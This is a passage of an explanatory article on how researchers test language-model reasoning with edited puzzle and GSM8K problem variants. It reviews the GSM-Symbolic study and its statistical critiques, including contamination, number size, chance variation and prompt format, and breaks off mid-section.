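# Perturbed and adversarially constructed variants of reasoning problems for language models

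## What problem variants are and what their failures could mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. These models solve school exercises, logic puzzles and competition mathematics, and researchers disagree about how they do it. One way to find out is to edit a problem that a model solves and pose the edited version, called a variant. Because the researcher knows exactly what changed, a wrong answer to a variant can be more informative than a wrong answer to a random question, though researchers usually need further tests to work out what the failure means.

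The wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, which is at least eleven centuries old, is a convenient example. A farmer has to take all three across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one of them. If the farmer leaves them behind together, the wolf will eat the goat or the goat will eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings and requires bringing the goat back once. A simpler variant has only a man and a goat, with a boat that holds both, so they can cross in one trip.

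In *A Man, A Boat, and a Goat — and a Chatbot!* (Mind Matters, 2024), the economist Gary Smith reports asking three chatbots nearly this question. All three gave long, wrong answers. ChatGPT had the man take the goat over, return alone, and then ferry a cabbage that wasn't in the question. Google's Gemini used four trips and wrote that the goat was never alone, although its second step leaves the goat alone. Microsoft's Copilot had the man leave the boat on the far bank and walk back.

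Smith concludes that these programs cannot reason logically, because they do not understand what words mean. But the cabbage allows another explanation. Nothing in the question suggests a cabbage, a return trip or a worry about leaving the goat alone, but all three are in the old puzzle. So the program may have been able to work out how to get a man and a goat across a river, but mistaken the question for the famous one. Four anecdotes are too few to show which explanation is right, the wording was loose, and nobody knows how often the same programs would have answered correctly on a second try.

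### GSM8K, chains of thought and contamination

Many of the original problems come from GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), a collection of word problems that Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021. It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, all of which need only the four basic operations of arithmetic. A model's accuracy is the share of test problems for which its final answer is right. The accuracy drop is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the variants, in percentage points. To make variants in bulk, a researcher can turn a problem into a template by replacing its names and numbers with variables and adding rules that keep each filled-in version, called an instance, solvable. A rule might require a division to come out whole. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built 100 such templates from GSM8K in *GSM-Symbolic*.

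A chain of thought is the working that a model writes before its answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) that the network does a limited amount of computation in each pass, which produces one piece of text, so a calculation whose length depends on the problem may not fit into a single pass. Written steps hold partial results that the next pass can start from. At first, users had to ask for the working. Reasoning models, an early example of which was OpenAI's o1 (September 2024), get extra training to write a long chain before they answer. A model that fails a variant when it must answer at once may solve it when it has room to write, so a failure is hard to interpret without knowing which condition applied.

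Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish this from a milder case, in which the training data contain the benchmark's practice problems but not its test problems. They compare a model trained on three GSM8K-style problems with one trained on 10,000. The first may still need some search to solve the next problem, while the second can solve it by something like muscle memory.

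Contamination alone can produce an accuracy drop. Suppose a model has a method that solves 80 of 100 test problems, and its training data included the answers to 10 of the other 20. It scores 90% on the originals and 80% on fresh instances. The method worked equally well on both sets, but ten points of the first score came from memorized answers.

### Three kinds of edit

People were editing river-crossing puzzles for use as tests long before language models. In 1998 the computer scientist John McCarthy drew up 20 elaborations of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, and *LLM+AL* (2025) reuses 16 of them. In the original puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. In one elaboration the boat is a rowboat, and in another everyone wears a different hat. McCarthy called these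 trivial and remarked that adding the rowboat "should not affect the reasoning". In a third, the biggest cannibal cannot share the boat with anybody, so the solver has to check whether the old plan still works.

The hats and the rowboat are answer-preserving edits, which leave the correct answer unchanged. Other examples are changing names, reordering sentences, and adding a distractor clause, a statement that should play no part in the solution. A model whose reasoning is general should give the same answer about as often as it did before the edit.

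An answer-changing edit alters the result but not the steps needed to reach it. For example, if a problem says Tim has 5 books and Mike has 7 and asks for the total, changing the numbers to 6 and 9 gives a different total, still found by adding the two numbers. Accuracy should hold here too, provided the new numbers are no harder to calculate with. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose number ranges close to those of the original problems for this reason.

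After a method-changing edit, the original solution method no longer works or is no longer needed. The man-and-goat puzzle is an example. A general reasoner should drop the old solution and find the new one. If the edit makes the problem easier, accuracy should rise or at least not fall.

The meaning of a pass or failure depends on the kind of edit. A model that had only stored the recipe "add the two numbers" would pass every redrawn version of the Tim and Mike problem. Passing a redraw is therefore weak evidence of general reasoning, while failing one suggests that the model lacks even a rote method. When an edit changes the method needed, the stored recipe gives the wrong answer, so a pass is stronger evidence of reasoning. A failure is weaker evidence against it, because the model may have confused two problems that look almost the same.

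### Missing procedure or failed recognition

On the missing-procedure account, a model fails a variant because it has no general method for problems of that kind. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that models instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". They allow that a model can match fairly abstract patterns of steps, not just memorized wording, but hold that this still falls short of formal reasoning. The less a problem resembles anything in the training data, the worse the replicated steps will fit it.

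On the failed-recognition account, the model has a sound method for the problem but mistakes it for a different problem and applies the wrong method. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) argue for something like this to explain why models fail trivialised puzzles, which are famous puzzles minimally edited to make the answer obvious. They attribute the failures at least partly to memory of the original puzzle rather than an inability to reason about the easy one. They also conclude that models mimic training data instead of truly reasoning, so the same researchers can support both accounts.

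An experiment with temperatures shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has learned a function or memorised its outputs. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both models did much better when the prompt mentioned the conversion, although the instruction already contained the whole formula. They may have learned the function, with the word "Celsius" helping them to apply it, or they may have memorised many temperature pairs that they could recall only when they saw that word. To make memorisation a less likely explanation, the researchers used only inputs above 500 that were not multiples of ten, which excluded 99.8% of the conversions they found in a sample of internet text. They still could not rule it out. An uninformative sentence about having to return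 an answer based on an input also raised accuracy, though by less than the mention of Celsius, so some of the gain had nothing to do with recognising the task.

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when the same logic appears in an unfamiliar setting. A context-shifted version of the crossing, for example, replaces the man, the goat and the boat with a nurse and a patient who must reach the third floor in a lift that holds both. If the model already had a method and the famous puzzle interfered with it, the model should now succeed. If it only borrowed steps from similar text, there is no reason to expect a general improvement, and losing the familiar wording may make performance worse. Malek and colleagues reason this way when they take failure on the trivialised puzzle, together with success on its context-shifted version, as evidence that memory of the puzzle's text caused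 the failure.

The inference has a gap. Ordinary text is full of people taking lifts, so the right answer about the nurse might come from another borrowed pattern that happens to fit. Success in one new setting shows that the model has some route to the answer, and it would take many settings, and larger problems, to show that the route is a general one. Other tests also separate the accounts, at least on paper:

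| Test | If the procedure is missing | If recognition failed |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the wrong answers | Mixed errors, such as the wrong operation on the right numbers | The original's answer, or pieces of its solution |
| A similar edit to a little-known problem | A drop here as well | Little or no drop |
| A warning that this is not the famous problem | Little help | Accuracy recovers |
| Larger problems of the same kind, plainly worded | Accuracy collapses beyond familiar sizes | Accuracy holds, apart from slips |

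The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. A program that had no method and only copied steps from the most similar text it had seen would also put a cabbage in its answer, because that text is the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle. A borrowed answer shows that the original puzzle interfered, but not that the model had a working method for it to interfere with. The context-shifted version and the warning bear more directly on whether it had one.

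### Ambiguous questions and ordinary slips

Some failures support neither account, because the model may have read an ambiguous question differently from its author. The man-and-goat question that Smith reprints leaves out how much the boat can carry, and someone who knows the old puzzle might assume that space is limited. The answers lose track of where the boat is, so they are wrong on any reading, but the ambiguity makes it less clear what they show. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* describes a less ambiguous version, in which a farmer has two chickens and a boat with room for one person and two animals. Models still proposed up to five crossings when one is enough.

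The fault can also lie wholly in the question. An earlier study counted models as failing river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that these puzzles have no solution, since a boat of that size is enough for at most five pairs.

Edits meant to preserve the answer need checking for the same reason. The example of Tim and Mike comes from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Math Word Problem Solvers* (Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021), which reworded problems automatically. One rewording changed a question about how many books they have together to "How many books do they have?" Most readers will still add, but the word that called for addition is gone. People asked to check the reworded problems judged that about 86% led to the same equation as the originals. The paper reports removing the ones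 that failed its checks. A study that skipped this step could count much of the remaining 14% as failures of reasoning.

The other rival explanation is that the model followed the right method but made a mistake, in arithmetic or by chance. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of getting all n steps right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 2% error rate per step, the model solves a four-step problem 92% of the time and an eight-step problem 85% of the time. An edit that doubles the number of steps from four to eight therefore lowers accuracy by seven points, even if the model's method stays the same. Malek and colleagues list this build-up of small errors among the causes of the failures they saw on long but simple tasks.

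The choice of problems also adds random variation to measured accuracy. A model whose true accuracy is 85% can easily score anywhere from about 81% to 89% on a set of 100 problems by chance. The difference between two separate sets of that size has a standard error of about five points, so a five-point drop in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Researchers can address these problems by using more instances, repeated attempts at the same problem, and control problems of equal length. Repeated attempts help distinguish slips from wrong methods because a wrong method is more likely to recur.

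### Competence and performance

The two accounts rest on the distinction between performance and competence, which the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) restates it so that it does not depend on human notions of knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent by freezing in the exam.

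Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily doubt that a good score shows competence, but much less often doubt that a bad score shows a lack of it. One of their examples is a dispute about variants. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that models matched or outperformed people on letter-string analogies, where a change to one string of letters has to be applied to another. Lewis and Mitchell then found that accuracy fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, a skill separate from analogy that the models were bad at.

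That reply needs a test to support it, because a claim of competence has no content if its defenders can blame every failure on some outside factor. Here researchers can name the factor and remove it by giving the model a tool that counts, then check whether accuracy returns. The failed-recognition account needs the same kind of evidence. Its defenders have to identify what misled the model, remove it, and show that the model then uses the method.

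Millière and Rathkopf describe such interference in small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. At one stage of training, a network already contains a circuit that solves the task in general, but answers it memorised earlier still cause errors on new problems. Accuracy rises once further training removes the memorised answers. They call this mechanistic interference. The example shows that interference is possible, but not how often it occurs in models trained on much of the internet, because these networks are small and learn only one task.

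Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, distinguish fundamental failures, which stem from how models are built and trained, from robustness issues, where apparently adequate performance becomes inconsistent under minor variations. They add that fundamental failures often appear as robustness issues, so a model that fails on a variant could be showing either, and the labels don't settle which.

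### Why a famous puzzle attracts wrong answers

McCoy and colleagues give a reason to expect models to do worse on variants. Models are trained to predict the next word of internet text, and their behaviour should reflect that training even when they are used for arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity, and better when the correct answer is probable text, even where probability should not matter.

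The main example in "Embers of Autoregression" is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2. The rule is equally simple for both, yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded the common cipher much better. GPT-4 also did better when the hidden message was a probable sentence, decoding 51% of messages correctly, compared with 13% when the message was an improbable string of words.

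The reasoning behind the prediction uses Bayes' rule. To find the most probable output for a given input is to find the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. With a cipher, only one message fits the input, so the first factor should determine the answer. But a trained network will have estimated that factor imperfectly, so several candidates will seem to fit to some degree, and the more common one will have the advantage. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it actually does. They also claim only that rare tasks are harder for models, not that models are incapable of them, so their argument is compatible with both accounts of failure.

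The same rule tells a reader when to treat an odd puzzle as a misprint of the famous one. Take the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle with one word changed, so that the boat holds the farmer and three items instead of one. Either the writer meant the famous puzzle and slipped, or the writer meant what the text says. Then

odds of a misprint = (P(meant famous) / P(meant altered)) × (P(text | meant famous) / P(text | meant altered)).

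Suppose, using invented but not absurd numbers, that 1,000 people set out to write the famous problem for every person who sets out to write an altered version. Suppose also that one in 10,000 of those writing the famous problem mistakenly types "three" for "one", and that one in 100 of those writing an altered version chooses exactly this change. The odds that "three" is a misprint are then 1,000 × (0.0001 / 0.01), or 10 to 1, so a reader guessing what the writer meant should assume a misprint, with about 91% confidence.

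Either of two changes to the inputs makes a misprint unlikely. If the reader knows that half of the puzzles in a pile are altered on purpose, as in a test, the first ratio is 1 instead of 1,000, and the chance of a misprint drops to about 1%. A larger edit has a similar effect, because a writer is very unlikely to accidentally leave out a wolf, a cabbage and the rule about eating. If the chance of such a slip is one in a billion, the odds of a misprint are one in 10,000 even in ordinary text, so ChatGPT was not making a sensible correction when it included a cabbage in its answer. The calculation could justify a model's mistake over a single altered word or digit, but not reading a famous puzzle into a plain question about a man and a goat.

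Some models explicitly reason about misprints. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, report that reasoning models took the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" for a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. By the arithmetic above, that guess is probably wrong, since few people write such a sentence by mistake. Human readers also correct apparent errors. In an experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often understood that the daughter received the candle.

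Training for reasoning reduced the effect of probability on accuracy but did not remove it, at least at first. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks. When they made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with the same letter, the gap between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order returned. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. These results are for models two and three years old, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its present size.

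### From 2021 to 2024

The first tests were on much smaller programs. In 2021 Kumar and colleagues attacked three neural networks that only turned word problems into equations. On one set of problems, the best network's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 35.6% when they moved the question to the front, and to 25.5% when they paraphrased sentences until the network gave a wrong equation. The second figure is a worst case, because they searched for paraphrases that caused errors. GSM8K appeared the same year and soon became a standard test for general language models. In 2023 Shi and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences into its problems, and McCoy and colleagues published their work on probability. More studies followed in 2024, when high scores on GSM8K had made people suspicious of it. Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems in its style to look for overfitting, and Srivastava and colleagues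 turned problems from MATH, a harder collection, into templates that could be refilled with new values. Nezhurina and colleagues varied the numbers in one short question about a girl's brothers and sisters, while Williams and Huckle collected 30 easy problems that models got wrong. That October, Mirzadeh and colleagues released their templates and claimed that the models they tested were not capable of formal reasoning.

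## Grade-school problems refilled from templates

The October 2024 claim rested on an experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple. They built a collection called GSM-Symbolic by taking 100 problems from the GSM8K test set and generating fifty versions of each, with new names and numbers. They then compared the accuracy of 25 models on the new versions with their accuracy on the originals. The steps of each solution stay the same, so even a model that applies a memorized method should keep its score. Most of the models lost a few points, and researchers have since disagreed about whether the drop reflects poor reasoning, arithmetic errors or chance.

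### From one problem to fifty

In the paper's example, a woman gets out toys for her nephew. She has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. The question is how many balls came in the tube, and the answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

In the template, the woman's name and the numbers become variables, and each number gets a range. The numbers of blocks, animals and rings (x, y and z) run from 5 to 100, the total from 100 to 500, and the answer from 85 to 200. One condition ties them together:

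x + y + z + answer = total.

A program draws values at random and keeps the ones that meet the condition. Other templates have other conditions, most commonly divisibility.

One instance of this template gives a woman called Valeria 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, so the tube held 238 − 148 = 90 balls. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, print one small model's attempt at it. The model added the first three numbers to get 158 instead of 148, subtracted 238 to get −80, and concluded that the problem contained an error. The scoring counts this as a failure like any other, although the model had picked out the right quantities and very nearly the right operations.

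Mirzadeh and colleagues used a program to confirm that none of the original values remained in each template's text, that the original values met the template's conditions, and that they led to the original answer. People also read ten random instances of each template. After testing the models, the researchers reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

### Names, numbers and extra clauses

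The 5,000 instances form 50 sets of 100, each with one instance of every template, so a model gets 50 scores on versions of the same exam. Twenty-one of the 25 models were open models from the Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Llama families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The other four came from OpenAI. Each prompt gave eight worked examples and then asked the model to think step by step. Except with OpenAI's two o1 models, the researchers always took the most probable next piece of text, so differences between the sets came from the questions and not from random sampling.

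According to the paper, 21 of the 25 models had a score on the original problems that was on the high side of their 50 new scores. The size of the drop varied widely between models. Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o fell from 95% to 94.9%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed names and numbers separately. When they changed only the names, the 50 scores centred close to the score on the original problems. When they changed only the numbers, the average was lower and the scores spread more widely. Changing both lowered the average and widened the spread further.

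Another set of versions changed the length of the problem. In one example, a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The version called M1 drops the cheaper rate, which raises the answer to $36. P1 adds a rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes, which lowers it to $24. P2 keeps that rate and adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers it to $18. A solver who ignored the added clauses would get P1 and P2 wrong. Some later papers describe these clauses as irrelevant, perhaps confusing them with GSM-NoOp, a separate version in which the added clause is meant to have no effect on the answer.

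| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One clause fewer (M1) | One more (P1) | Two more (P2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 53.0 | 23.3 | 8.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 87.6 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 84.4 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 80.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
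| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

(Accuracy in per cent. The ending "-it" marks a model with extra training to follow instructions.)

### The inference to pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as support for their view that models copy steps from their training data. They argue that a grade-school student who understood the mathematics would not do better or worse because the names had changed. They also point out that accuracy falls faster with each added clause, although the number of steps should grow steadily.

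The larger drop in accuracy from new numbers than from new names is weaker evidence that models copy reasoning steps than it seems. A model that copied steps would apply them to the new numbers too, and should still get the right answer. Memorised answers or harder arithmetic would explain the difference more directly. A model that has memorised the answer to an original problem can repeat it correctly when only the names change, but new numbers make that answer wrong. If the new numbers are also harder to calculate with, that will lower accuracy only on the versions that use them. Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves mention contamination as a possible cause of the high scores on the originals.

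The longer versions are better evidence that something beyond arithmetic goes wrong, at least in the small models. The researchers extracted the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found that the two sides matched 98.9% of the time on GSM8K and 97.1% of the time on P2. If the mismatched equations on P2 were the model's only errors, and each one made the final answer wrong, a problem would need about 30 calculations to bring accuracy down to the model's actual 41.8%. The phone call problem with both extra clauses needs fewer than ten. So this model often set up the longer problems wrongly, which is roughly what the missing-procedure account predicts for problems beyond the usual size.

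The accelerating drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that one clause does not always add exactly one step, and in the phone example, adding the second rate alone raises the number of calculations from one to four. The pattern also did not hold for every model, since o1-preview scored higher on P2 (94.0%) than on the ordinary instances (92.7%).

They also tried to teach models to solve the longer problems. Putting worked P1 examples in the prompt did not help on P2. Training Phi-3.5 on 10,000 P1 instances, from 50 templates not used in the test, slightly raised its score on P1 and lowered it on P2. From this they conclude that more training data will probably not improve reasoning. One small model is weak evidence for that conclusion, particularly when o1-preview was already solving the same problems in the same paper.

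### How far scores vary by chance

Gemma2-9b's best and worst scores across the 50 sets differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it interesting that scores vary at all, because the reasoning steps are the same in every set. But a model that makes occasional mistakes will score differently on different sets of 100 questions, and the size of that variation can be calculated.

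Suppose a model has the same probability p of solving every question. The number it gets right in a set of 100 then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin, and its standard deviation is

√(100 × p × (1 − p)).

For Gemma2-9b, p is 0.791 and the standard deviation is 4.1 points. In 50 independent draws from a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the highest and lowest are on average about 4.5 standard deviations apart. Chance alone should therefore separate this model's best and worst sets by about 18 points, more than the paper reports.

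Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) made much the same comparison using confidence intervals, and also read the ranges for two more models off the paper's charts. They later revised their critique for a conference as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*.

| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation expected by chance | Reported standard deviation | Best-to-worst gap expected by chance | Reported gap |
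|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 20 | about 12 |
| Gemma2-9b | 79.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 18 | over 12 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 17 | about 15 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 10 | about 7 |

The real scores vary less than the formula predicts because some templates are easier than others. Imagine a model that always solves 80 of the templates and never solves the other 20. It scores exactly 80 on every set, with no spread at all, although the formula with p = 0.8 predicts a standard deviation of 4 points. In general, if template t has its own probability of success, the variance of a set's score is

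100 × [p(1 − p) − variance of the templates' probabilities],

where p is now the average. Every set contains one instance of each template, so the mix of easy and hard questions never changes, and differences in difficulty can only reduce the spread. The equal-difficulty figure is an upper estimate for this reason, provided that the model's successes within a set are independent of each other.

Some variation within templates remains, and Mirzadeh and colleagues are right that a perfect reasoner would show none. When Długosz and colleagues later reran the experiment on 20 models, even the most consistent, Gemma2-27b-it, gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 44 of the 100 templates. Gemma-7b did so on 90.

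Mixed results are weak evidence of pattern matching, though, because occasional slips also produce them. A model that uses the correct method but has a 2% error rate per step solves a four-step problem 92% of the time, so it has only about a 2% chance of solving all 50 instances of such a template.

In a reply added to the published paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues say that they and their critics hold different views of what reasoning is. They argue that a true reasoner that solves an original problem should also solve every copy with the names changed, and that people with scratch paper would almost never make mistakes on arithmetic this easy. Gemma2-9b fails this standard of reliability, but the failure does not show whether the model lacked a method or applied one inconsistently.

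Ivanova and colleagues also dispute the claim that a wider spread of scores on the longer problems shows pattern matching getting harder. The variance of a score is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is accuracy, so scores should spread out anyway as accuracy drops towards 50%. This perhaps doesn't explain the whole increase. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on P2 have a reported standard deviation of 6.3 points, but the expected maximum for sets of 100 problems is 5.0. The discrepancy would disappear if the P2 sets were smaller than the paper says, since the maximum for sets of 50 is about 7.

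### Are the drops larger than chance?

The drop below the originals could be real even if the spread between sets is ordinary. Ivanova and colleagues tested the drop for each model with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the model's true accuracy were the same on both collections. At the usual 5% threshold, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new instances (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2) and one did significantly better (Llama3-8b).

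Two of those four results look like errors in the published table. It gives Gemma-7b and Gemma-7b-it the same average on the new instances, 25.6%, and the same standard deviation to two decimal places, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Llama3-8b also has the same figures as its instruction-trained version. Different models are very unlikely to agree so closely over 5,000 questions, so somebody probably copied the entries across. The rerun by Długosz and colleagues supports this. In it, Gemma-7b scored 47.7% on the new instances, a drop of 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and Llama3-8b lost 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6.

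Mirzadeh and colleagues had instead used a one-sample t-test and found significant drops in the great majority of models they checked. That test finds too many drops because it treats the score on the originals as exact. Gemma2-9b's average over 50 sets is uncertain by only about 0.4 points, so a drop of 7.9 points looks enormous. But the model answered the originals only once, and its score on any single set varies by about 3 points, so the drop is about 2.6 standard deviations, which is still notable. Fisher's test is too cautious and probably finds too few drops, because it treats all questions as equally hard and ignores that each original has matching instances. In their reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

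Ivanova and colleagues looked for a general trend using one model from each family, since closely related models do not provide independent evidence. They formed two groups of seven, one with the largest model from each family and one with the smallest, and compared scores with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the sizes and directions of the differences. The two-sided p-values were 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest. The researchers call this some evidence, although weak, of a general decline.

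### Larger numbers

Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the toy template's ranges cannot produce the original problem. They require a total of at least 100 and an answer of at least 85, but the original total was 62 and the original answer was 14. The published checks evidently did not test whether the original values fell inside the ranges, at least for this template.

Ivanova and colleagues then measured how much such a change could matter. They gave two small models plain addition questions and fitted a curve to each model's results. Each extra digit in the two numbers cut the odds of a right answer by about 23% for Phi-3.5-mini and about 34% for Llama3-8b-instruct. Carrying lowered the odds further for Llama but had no clear effect on Phi. From these curves, they estimated that Phi had an 82.1% chance of getting all three calculations in the toy problem right with the published ranges,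 and an 86.6% chance with smaller ranges that include the original values. The 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points that Phi lost overall. For Llama the difference was only 0.8 points.

This is one template out of 100, and Mirzadeh and colleagues have counterevidence. Two other models, Gemma2-9b and Phi3-Medium, made almost no mistakes when adding numbers of up to four digits. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the new problems have more three-digit answers and fewer one- and two-digit ones, but say the range of numbers does not increase significantly.

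Their own check on equations suggests an intermediate effect. Gemma2-9b-it's equations were correct 98.9% of the time on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new instances. Over four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2.3 points. The paper reports a 7.9-point drop for this model, so arithmetic would account for less than a third of it. But the same model lost only 3.4 points in the rerun by Długosz and colleagues, and arithmetic could account for most of that.

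### A rerun with better statistics

Długosz and colleagues repeated the main experiment on 20 of the 21 open models and kept the result for every single question, which Ivanova and colleagues had not been able to get. This let them use a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows each template to have its own level of difficulty. They fitted one to each language model separately. In symbols, if P is the probability of a correct answer,

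log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × V + u(t).

V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a refilled one, and u(t) is how much easier or harder template t is than average. P / (1 − P) is the odds of a correct answer, so b measures how those odds change when the same template gets new values. For Phi-2, the odds of answering a refilled question correctly were 0.23 times the odds for the original.

To estimate the uncertainty in b, they redrew the 100 templates at random 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and refitted the equation each time. They resampled whole templates because the 50 versions of one problem are not independent. An earlier analysis based on a single fit had led to a different conclusion in 14 of 132 cases, so results near the threshold call for caution.

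Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop when each was tested alone. Twenty tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average even if no model has a real drop, so Długosz and colleagues also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. Only Phi-2's drop remained significant after the correction.

They conclude that the effect is much less common than the original paper implied. In their figures, however, accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. These results are not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems and several are closely related. Still, the consistent drop suggests that the originals were easier for these models, whether because the models had seen them or because the numbers were smaller.

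Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers had grown by comparing the distributions of whole numbers in the two sets of questions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic, which is the widest gap between the two cumulative curves, was 0.12. This means that the share of numbers below some value is 12 percentage points smaller in the refilled problems than in the originals. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

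They then gave every question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text. The original toy problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, has a load of 5.1. Valeria's version, with 71, 47, 30 and 238, has a load of 7.4. Adding this load to the equation gives

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × V + c × load + u(t),

with the load measured from its average. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74, so going from the original toy problem to Valeria's would roughly halve them.

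Larger numbers were associated with significantly lower accuracy in four of the eight models that had shown a drop. After adjustment for number load, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight. Number size explains a good part of the drop in some models and little in others. In Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio for refilled questions rose from 0.33 to 0.59, where 1 would mean no effect. In Gemma-2b, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, and the drop lost significance mainly because it had been close to the threshold before the adjustment.

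### Four other ways of asking

Długosz and colleagues next gave the eight models the same questions with four different versions of the worked examples in the prompt. One version reworded the solutions. A second also laid them out under headings for the given quantities, the quantity to find and the solution. In the other two, the models had to write a short Python program, with or without the three-part layout, so the computer did the arithmetic and the model only had to set up the calculation.

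The table shows the accuracy drop from originals to refilled problems, in percentage points. A negative number means the model did better on the refilled problems.

| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Reworded with headings | Python | Python with headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20.3 | 8.0 | 17.0 | −3.6 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 5.8 | −2.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 8.2 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
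| Gemma-2-9b | 7.9 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.6 | 4.4 | 2.8 | −7.1 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-2b | 7.0 | 10.1 | −2.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Mathstral-7B | 6.9 | 4.3 | 0.3 | −3.9 | −1.6 |

In five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the other prompts. It was still significant for Phi-2 with both reworded prompts, Gemma-2b with the first reworded prompt, and Phi-3.5-mini with the plain Python prompt (p = 0.0495). The average drop across the eight models was 9.2 points with the original prompt, 4.0 and 3.2 with the reworded prompts, and −0.4 and 1.3 with the two Python prompts.

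Some of that shrinkage would have happened anyway, because the eight models were selected for this part of the study for their large first measured drop, and a result selected for being large tends to be smaller when measured again. Długosz and colleagues report accuracy with the new prompts only for these eight, so readers cannot tell from the published figures how much of the shrinkage comes from this selection.

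They propose a different cause for different models, and the cases vary in how convincing they are.

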